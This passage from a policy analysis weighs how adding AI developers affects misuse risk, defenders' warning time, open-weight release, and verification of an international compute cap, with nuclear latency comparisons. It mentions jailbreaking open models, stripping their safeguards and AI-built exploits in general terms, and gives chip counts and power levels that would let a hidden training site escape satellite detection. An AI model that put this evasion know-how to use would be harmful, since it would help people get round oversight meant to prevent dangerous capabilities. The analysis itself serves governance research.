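### How a model reaches a misuser

Each extra developer could increase the danger from any of these people, but the number of developers matters more for some of these people than for others.

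| Route | Effect of adding developers | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access controls | Misusers can pick the laxest service, so one is enough | Partly, by closing accounts and improving filters |
| Theft of weights | Each developer is another target | No |
| Open release | One release serves everyone, and similar ones add little | No |
| Use by a state | Each state with its own developer is another possible misuser | Rarely, if the state controls the developer |

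Someone who wants help with an attack can try every service and use the one that refuses least. A new developer therefore reduces everyone's protection only if its controls are laxer than all the others'. Some newcomers would probably have such lax controls, given how much late entrants' models vary in their resistance to jailbreaks.

Each added developer makes theft more likely because, as calculated earlier, each is another independent chance of a security failure. However, a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so a theft doesn't always give criminals access to the model.

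Open release needs only one willing developer, and later developers can justify their own releases by pointing to what is already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan a biological attack more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable for a single release, but small increases compound. If ten successive releases each raised a novice's chance of success by a tenth of its previous value, each developer could truthfully say that it had added little, but the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as it started.

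A government that wants to misuse a model can order its own developer to help, even a careful one. For this kind of misuse, the number of states with developers matters more than the number of companies, so five developers under one government add only one possible misuser. A state that rents a foreign model can lose access if it uses the model to attack its neighbours or repress its citizens, but a state with its own developer doesn't face that check. Supporters of a multipolar frontier value this independence, but it would protect abusive governments as well as decent ones.

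The number of developers matters most for misuse by criminals and terrorists when every developer guards its weights. A sixth developer could then be the first to publish a ceiling-level model, but if one of the existing five has already published one, the sixth adds almost nothing to what criminals and terrorists can do. A licence quota would therefore give little protection without a rule on open release.

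In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the danger of misuse as low under a global halt, under a single American project, and in a standoff where rival powers threaten to sabotage one another's work. They rate it as high only if private companies carry on with little regulation, which they expect would lead to the open release of very capable models.

### Why leaders usually meet dangers first

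Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability spreads even if nobody leaks or publishes a model. A developer spends an amount of money, i, on training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, and a fixed budget buys better performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

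Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability. The performance effect lets everyone, including the leaders, get more from the same budget. A company with a large budget reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and then individuals. By the time the capability has spread, the leaders have usually moved further ahead.

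Society gets some protection when leading developers reach a dangerous capability first. They can warn governments before others can reproduce it, and can use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors.

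The warning can fail if a company tests poorly, since it may then learn of a danger only after its users do. Some dangerous capabilities may also appear first in specialised models that need little compute. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI agreement would begin monitoring. A cap on large runs would not cover similar tools, which they think could help people develop biological weapons.

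### What happens to the warning under a cap

Pilz and colleagues also consider what happens when better performance stops being useful, as it did for reading handwritten digits once programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Further efficiency gains then help the leaders little but still bring followers closer. A compute cap narrows the gap in a similar way, because leaders can no longer stay ahead by spending more on larger training runs.

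Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and a dangerous capability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If methods improve threefold each year for both, the leader reaches the capability after 2.1 years and the follower after 4.2, which gives defenders 2.1 years' warning. Now suppose a cap holds the leader at 10^26 FLOP and the follower enlarges its training runs to match within two years. Both reach the capability after 2.1 years, and the warning disappears. Keeping methods secret would preserve some of the warning, but Plan A's policy of publishing nearly all research would remove most of that.

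A cap that limits compute but lets capability rise could therefore leave defenders worse prepared for each new danger, although the dangers might arrive more slowly. If the cap also holds capability steady, defenders face a fixed set of threats. Followers would still match the leaders' existing capabilities, perhaps within months, but no stronger model would appear while defenders were still dealing with the last one.

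At the ceiling, leaders that own more chips could still run more copies of their models to look for flaws and detect attacks. Pilz and colleagues think this advantage could make up for some of the lost lead, at least against attackers with few chips of their own.

### How much warning there is now

The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is a useful measure of the warning period, because anyone can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

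For cyberattacks, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. A long attempt at that attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model.

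These estimates are uncertain in both directions. AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, but its simulated networks also had no defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months on cyber capabilities from a different set of tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch's general index, its four-month lag would become nearly eight months. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, adds that such comparisons use simple, standard setups instead of the coding tools that models learn to use in training.

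Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 in the month it came out, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Leading companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use their models' strongest cyber functions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai copied part of this approach with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model for two weeks before it published the weights.

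Mozilla's experience shows how much defenders can do with early access. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it gained access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

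But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. By late October an open model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. Epoch AI used it to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Defenders therefore need time to distribute and install fixes as well as to write them, and two weeks of early access is very little for an organisation that updates its computers once a year.

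### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on biological weapons comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

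Access to the models did not clearly help. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes when participants needed specific DNA sequences and materials.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. Participants with models got further on most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

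The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much stronger. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. Neither result shows that a novice could now do the physical work. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

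The evidence is therefore more reassuring for a low cap than for a high one. Scher and colleagues would set their ceiling below the compute used for several well-known 2025 models, so new models under it would at first be unlikely to help novices much more than the models in the trial did. There is no such evidence for a cap of 10^27 FLOP. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

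### Preparing for the spread instead of preventing it

Some researchers think governments should focus mostly on withstanding misuse. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling how AI develops and spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

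Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why permanent denial is so difficult. She separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A government can watch the few developers at the frontier. But the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling, so the government has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

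She proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, or by forecasting a dangerous capability sooner so that this work starts earlier.

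Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In a follow-up essay, also for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. They also call it brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared.

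Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is software security. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made them part of routine testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

A compute cap is compatible with most of this argument. Toner excludes policies aimed at the frontier and the danger of AI systems escaping human control from her criticism. Defenders have only a few months' buffer partly because stronger models keep arriving, so a cap could give them more time. But the warning about brittleness also applies to a cap, since a sudden gain in efficiency would weaken the cap.

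### Attacks that outpace defence

Resilience works only if defenders can keep up. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because some technologies, especially biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that better models may not be enough for defence. For example, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

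Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control some of these. This is a strong answer for novices who order from commercial suppliers, because screening orders works regardless of which model the novice used or how many developers exist. It is weaker for states, which may have their own laboratories and suppliers. It also depends on every supplier screening orders, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't.

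Whether these models help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity depends on who is defending. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model within days and most hospitals don't.

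Toner accepts that preparation might fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together. This is the strongest reason to combine preparation with a cap. Preparation deals with capabilities that have already spread, and a cap can limit how many new ones defenders face at once.

### What defenders need from a cap

Defenders benefit only if the cap holds capability roughly steady, because otherwise they would be preparing for models that were already out of date. The cap therefore needs the falling ceiling or the research restrictions discussed earlier. Research restrictions would be hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, which found that researchers had developed around half of the methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

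The agreement would also need a rule that delays open release long enough for the slowest important defenders to prepare. Suppose hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable systems, and a developer publishes a ceiling-level model six months after the first one appears. The hospitals are then exposed for 18 months, however quickly browser makers act. Holding back the weights for two years would prevent this, provided nobody stole them and no service let attackers use the model in the meantime. The rule would have to bind every developer that can reach the ceiling, including those whose governments favour open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk does not yet cover open ones.

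Early access should extend to defenders in countries without a frontier developer, because attackers can reach those countries' hospitals and power grids too. It would have to be selective, since each new user could leak or misuse the model. Once many developers have reached the ceiling, governments can't count on a leader to find each danger first. The agreement could require any developer that finds a danger to report it confidentially, and require the others to hold back any model with the same capability while defenders prepare.

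None of this would help if governments wasted the time. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments neglect resilience because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies can be done with a single executive order. A cap could make the neglect worse by making the danger seem dealt with. To prevent this, the parties could agree to raise the ceiling only after tests showed that hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers could withstand attacks using current models. Companies that wanted a higher ceiling would then have a reason to help pay for those defences.

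## How verification changes as the number of actors grows

A compute cap, a licence quota and a delay on open release all depend on inspectors who can tell whether developers are complying. Each new developer adds to the inspectors' work. But their hardest job is finding undeclared training sites, and how hard that is depends less on how many developers are allowed to train than on how few chips a forbidden run would need.

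### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a cap into three tasks. Inspectors must keep monitored chips from prohibited use, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The researchers conclude that the first two tasks would remain feasible as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation, but that finding undeclared chips would not.

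To monitor known chips, inspectors would work on site with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of developers' declared work. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. Because they would monitor every known chip, they would not miss a violation just because it was small. This assumes the chips are designed for AI, since older and general-purpose chips lack the security features that some of these checks need.

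New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new production as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

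Governments do not yet track chips in this way. Export controls cover the sale of a chip but not where it ends up, and *5G CATS* (2026) cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In the cases the paper describes, investigators used records to reconstruct how the chips were diverted months or years after it happened.

The chips already in use are the main problem. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and the ones it located hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, but knowing the owner is not always enough to locate the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a million H100s could carry out about 340 runs of 10^25 FLOP at once,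 or three of 10^27.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow afterwards. The hidden chips could still become more useful. If efficiency tripled every year, as in the pessimistic case used earlier, 1,000 hidden chips could do in two years' time what 9,000 can do today.

### Which ceilings a hidden site could break

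Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

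The table compares this limit with the chips needed for a run at each proposed ceiling. The last column shows how long a site at the limit, with 10,000 H100s, would take to complete the same run.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power needed | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | 8 years |

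Only the highest ceiling would force a violator to use a site that satellites could easily find. A site far below the limit could break the 10^24 ceiling, and one with less than a third of the chips could break the 10^25 ceiling within 100 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

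Tax records could help find chips that satellites miss. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that a business which buys $10 million worth of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction. At the 2025 price given earlier, $10 million buys about 320 H100s, just enough for a 100-day run at the lowest ceiling. Tax records are therefore a promising way to find a company's undeclared chips, but they would be much less useful against a government hiding its own.

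### What more developers add to the work

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the checks are technically possible. They leave out law, commerce, national sovereignty and how rival states would check one another, which are the problems that grow most as more developers and states join.

| Burden | What it mainly depends on | Effect of going from five developers to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declared training runs | Number of runs | Six times the work if each developer trains equally often |
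| Protecting secrets | Number of developers, and of governments that send inspectors | More secrets, and probably more people who see them |
| Settling disputes | Number of states | Small if the newcomers are in the same few states, large if they are not |
| Watching known chips | Number and size of sites | None if newcomers rent space at existing sites |
| Tracking new chips | Number of factories and suppliers | Almost none |
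| Finding hidden sites | Height of the ceiling | Little, although more people would know how to use hidden chips |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, but the number of inspectors grows with the number of companies. If each company needed 20 inspectors, five companies would need 100 and 30 would need 600. Governments might find it harder to recruit 600 qualified inspectors than to pay them, because anyone who can judge an AI lab's training code could also get a job at an AI lab.

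Inspectors also learn secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that transparency can compromise security, because even basic facts about how much computing capacity a state has, or where it is located, can be strategically valuable. In an agreement between two states, each admits inspectors from one rival. If 20 states each insisted on sending their own inspectors, every state would have to admit inspectors from 19 others. A joint inspectorate would avoid this, but all 20 states would have to trust its staff.

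Disputes can also multiply as the number of states grows. Two states form one pair that might quarrel over an inspection, while 20 states form 190 pairs. Most pairs would have little to argue about, but an accusation against one state could draw in its allies.

More training runs also mean more false alarms. Suppose that checks wrongly flag 1% of honest runs, and each developer carries out two runs a year. There would be a false alarm about once in ten years with five developers, and about once every 20 months with 30. The search for hidden sites also produces false alarms, but their number depends on how many buildings inspectors have to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would have about 3 to 13 false leads above 10 MW and 100 to 300 above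 0.1 MW. Lowering the ceiling could therefore add far more false alarms than admitting 25 new developers.

### How many models inspectors would have to check

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models will pass various levels of training compute. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30–40% of it to train the models they release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

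| Training compute above | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast was close to the first counts. Epoch AI found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with the forecast of 23, and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that rate, the total would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, matching the median forecast. This is only a weak test of the figures for 2028. The 2024 forecast was also easier to get right because the two researchers set the size of that year's largest model from real data. They warn that their medians are probably too low because the database they used leaves out less notable models.

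These forecasts are for the number of models, not developers, and one company may release several models a year. They also assume that nobody imposes a cap. Under a cap, developers who would have exceeded it would presumably train models just below it instead, and inspectors would still have to check those models.

A cap would also cause models to accumulate at the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far. That number stays steady because the largest model keeps getting larger and older models fall behind. Under a fixed ceiling, older models would stop falling behind, so the number near the ceiling would grow, as it does above any fixed level of compute. For example, the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028.

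The load would be heavier under the MIRI agreement, which requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. By the end of 2023 the database contained 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, and it misses many smaller models.

### A comparison with nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors already check many sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards (checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons) in 190 states, with more than 3,000 field verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The numbers of activities and locations were similar in 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 11 days per location, and is equivalent to 38 people in the field every day. These figures exclude office staff, laboratories and equipment.

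If a compute agreement covered only data centres above 10 MW, its inspectors would have about as many sites as the IAEA, or fewer. If it covered all those above 0.1 MW, they would have eight to 23 times as many as the IAEA. An agreement with a high ceiling could therefore resemble nuclear safeguards in scale, even with many member states, but one with a low ceiling would need a much larger inspectorate or a way to reduce the number of sites.

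Data centres may also need closer attention than nuclear plants. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb within a month, according to IAEA (2025), a report on Iran. Monthly visits to a data centre would catch a run of 10^25 FLOP before it finished only if the site had fewer than about 9,600 H100s. At larger sites, inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously. They would also depend more on records, because they cannot directly measure past computation the way they can measure uranium on arrival.

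The same report describes how a single state can delay verification. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that a check of its declared stock of highly enriched uranium was overdue. An inspectorate may be unable to give an assurance about the state that most worries its members, even if it can handle the 189 others.

Nuclear inspectors face a growing workload as well. Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, says in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the amount of material and number of facilities under safeguards keep increasing. Members of a compute agreement would have to decide early who pays for such growth, since the agreement's survival can depend on its cost. In the model of two rival powers in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start.

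### Bringing many developers into a few sites

Thirty developers who train in five places are easier to inspect than 30 who each have a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that concentrating AI chips reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial, and they mention export controls as a way to do this. But export controls would keep late entrants out. An agreement could instead let them train up to the ceiling in shared facilities, without owning the chips.

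Sharing data centres is practical when the compute ceiling is low. If 30 developers each did two training runs a year at 10^25 FLOP, they would keep about 48,000 H100s busy all year, which a single large data centre could hold. At 10^27 FLOP they would need 4.8 million, almost a quarter of the world's frontier AI chips. Low ceilings make hidden sites hardest to find, but they also make it easiest for inspectors to bring all permitted training together.

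Shared facilities would also simplify the rule. If developers could train large models only in a few named places, inspectors who found a large run anywhere else would not have to work out whether it was below the ceiling.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and protect together. The parties would have to trust the building, its equipment and its guards. Scher and Thiergart want a similar facility for a smaller purpose, letting inspectors rerun samples of declared work without leaking secrets. They call even this "a tall order". Chips with confidential computing can already run code that both sides have reviewed while keeping each side's data private, but the board doubts that this protection would withstand every attack by a state.

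A shared site creates new risks. One successful spy could steal the methods and models of many developers. The host state could seize the site or cut off a developer it disliked. Inspectors would value being able to shut down a whole site from one point, but a late entrant might see that as a threat. Dividing the 48,000 chips among five sites in different countries would reduce these risks, and each site could still complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Late entrants would also want guaranteed time on the chips, since an incumbent that controlled the queue could keep them waiting for years.

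Even with shared training sites, companies would need chips elsewhere to answer their customers' questions. Most of today's AI chips can do both this work (inference) and training, so inspectors would have to keep watching them. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips, leaving enough for inference but too little for the groups to train a model together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may not work for long, because researchers are learning to train models over slower connections.

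### Chips that can run models but not train them

A group of more than two dozen researchers went further in October 2026 and proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips could run approved models but would be impractical for training new ones, and some would have the model built into their circuits. The economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday explain the plan in Mint. They call it a "hardwired pause" and think it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

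Under the plan, additional AI users would add little to inspectors' work. A hundred states could build data centres full of inference-only chips, and inspectors would not need to search those sites for secret training. They would concentrate on chip factories and the shrinking stock of older chips.

The older chips would remain a problem for some time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that new AI chips take years to design and make, and even longer to displace those already in use. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would need to find and register "the vast majority" of existing chips. Whether that would be enough depends on the size of the training runs they want to prevent. If they missed 1% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would remain outside the system. In 100 days, these could not complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, but they could complete about 70 runs of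 10^25.

Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and argues that nobody could easily pretend to be using that many chips for something else. This is a good argument that inspectors could stop anyone from advancing the present frontier. It gives less assurance that they could enforce a low ceiling on compute, or stop someone from training a frontier model ten years from now that needs far fewer chips.

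A hardwired pause would also keep followers behind the leaders. Companies with approved models would have the best AI for as long as the pause lasted, and the Mint article concedes that they could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. The article allows for internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. If the preserves let late entrants train up to the leaders' level, they would serve as the shared facilities described above. If they did not, the plan would be easy to verify largely because it stopped followers from catching up.

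Experts disagree widely about whether such hardware could satisfy rival states. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for chips with built-in verification range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Inference-only chips need to do less than chips that report on their own work, but a government would still need to be convinced that they contained no hidden way to train models.

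### Checking limits on research in more countries

The research bans that many supporters want alongside a cap would be much harder to check than limits on training. Useful experiments often need fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size worldwide. A 100-day training run at even the lowest ceiling in the earlier table would need 36 times as many chips.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help with verification. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look best for finding secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. For known companies, he favours AI systems that read research code and alert inspectors only when they find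 something suspicious. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agreement could require the same at AI labs.

Most of these measures become harder to apply as more countries take part. Each country would need laws that define forbidden research, courts willing to approve searches, and protection for people who report their own government. A dictatorship might agree to all of this and still arrest whistleblowers. It might also welcome the surveillance. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures to repress critics or suppress legitimate research.

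Catch-up would increase the number of people inspectors have to watch. If an average frontier developer employed 500 skilled researchers, five developers would have 2,500 and 30 would have 15,000. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut the total effort on forbidden research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. For 15,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 150 to 1,500 people working on it. This estimate is informal, and the actual reduction would depend heavily on enforcement. Researchers could also move to the country with the weakest enforcement, if it had chips for them to use.

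Secret researchers would have trouble using what they found. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so they would need more chips to test them. If they took a new method to a monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice that it was undeclared. Shared training sites would make this review easier by putting the code for every permitted run in a few places. Inspectors would miss a method that someone both developed and used on hidden chips.

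AI systems that can do research would make verification harder. Today a secret project needs skilled people, who may talk, resign or attract the attention of intelligence agencies. Once AI can do most of the work, the project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge, and recommends preventing the development and spread of models that can automate AI research. If the cap were high enough to permit such models, every frontier developer could continue forbidden research with hardly any staff.

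## Ceiling-level capability as a head start on breaking the agreement

Inspectors might take months to find a secret training run, and might never find some. The safety of an agreement therefore also depends on how much more capability a violator needs to reach a prohibited model, and how fast it can gain it. A state that breaks the cap starts from whatever the cap allowed it to build. Once late entrants have reached the ceiling, more states are close to being able to build a prohibited model, even if none of them intends to build one.

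### Latency and breakout time

In nuclear policy, latency means that a state could build a weapon quickly but has not built one. Breakout is a move, open or secret, from permitted activity to building the prohibited weapon. Breakout time is usually the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Making this material is by far the hardest step, though the state would need more time to turn it into a usable weapon.

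Negotiators can lengthen breakout time without eliminating latency. The Obama administration said the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran would extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Iran kept some of its enrichment equipment but accepted limits on its centrifuges and stock of uranium. The extra months were meant to give other governments time to notice a breakout and agree on a response. The response window is the time they have to do both before the breakout becomes decisive.

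A universal compute cap would permit latency too, since any member could train up to the ceiling. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) similarly thought nuclear latency might spread because the rules against nuclear weapons allow much of the technology behind them.

### Whether latency deters or provokes

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that gained the ability to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, only ten of which acquired them. This is evidence that states close to a forbidden capability do not always seize it. But it is weak evidence of how often such states break promises, since some of the ten, including the United States, built their bombs before any treaty restricted them.

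Researchers disagree about how nuclear latency affects a state's security. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other countries were less likely to start military disputes with latent states. Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

Latent states have also tried to use their position in negotiations. In 1977 a Yugoslav general warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) found that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build the bomb, while many others failed. He had argued in *Atomic Leverage* (2017) that the threat works best for states with moderate latency. This is probably because a state far from a bomb cannot credibly threaten to build one, and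 a state very close to one cannot credibly promise to stop. A late entrant at the compute ceiling might try the same tactic, offering to stay in the agreement in return for chips or money.

Matthew Fuhrmann's later work may explain why the earlier studies disagree. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) described a new database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He compared how pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations before and after one of them gained this technology. If that state showed restraint, the rivals' foreign policies became 8–12% more similar over at least the next six years. If it was racing to build a bomb, they became 10–32% less similar. Racing programmes also carried a significant risk of preventive attack and set off arms races. UN votes are an indirect measure of security, but the pattern fits both earlier findings,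 since a study that mixed restrained and racing programmes could get either result.

Even a restrained state cannot retaliate with a weapon it has not built yet. Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker may hope to win, or to destroy the nuclear facilities, before the defender can finish a bomb. Iraq began a crash programme after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991, but the American-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait by the end of February. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) lists three conditions that make latent deterrence most likely to succeed: the state can make the nuclear material, it can reassure others that it is not determined to arm, and the stakes are high enough to make its threats credible.

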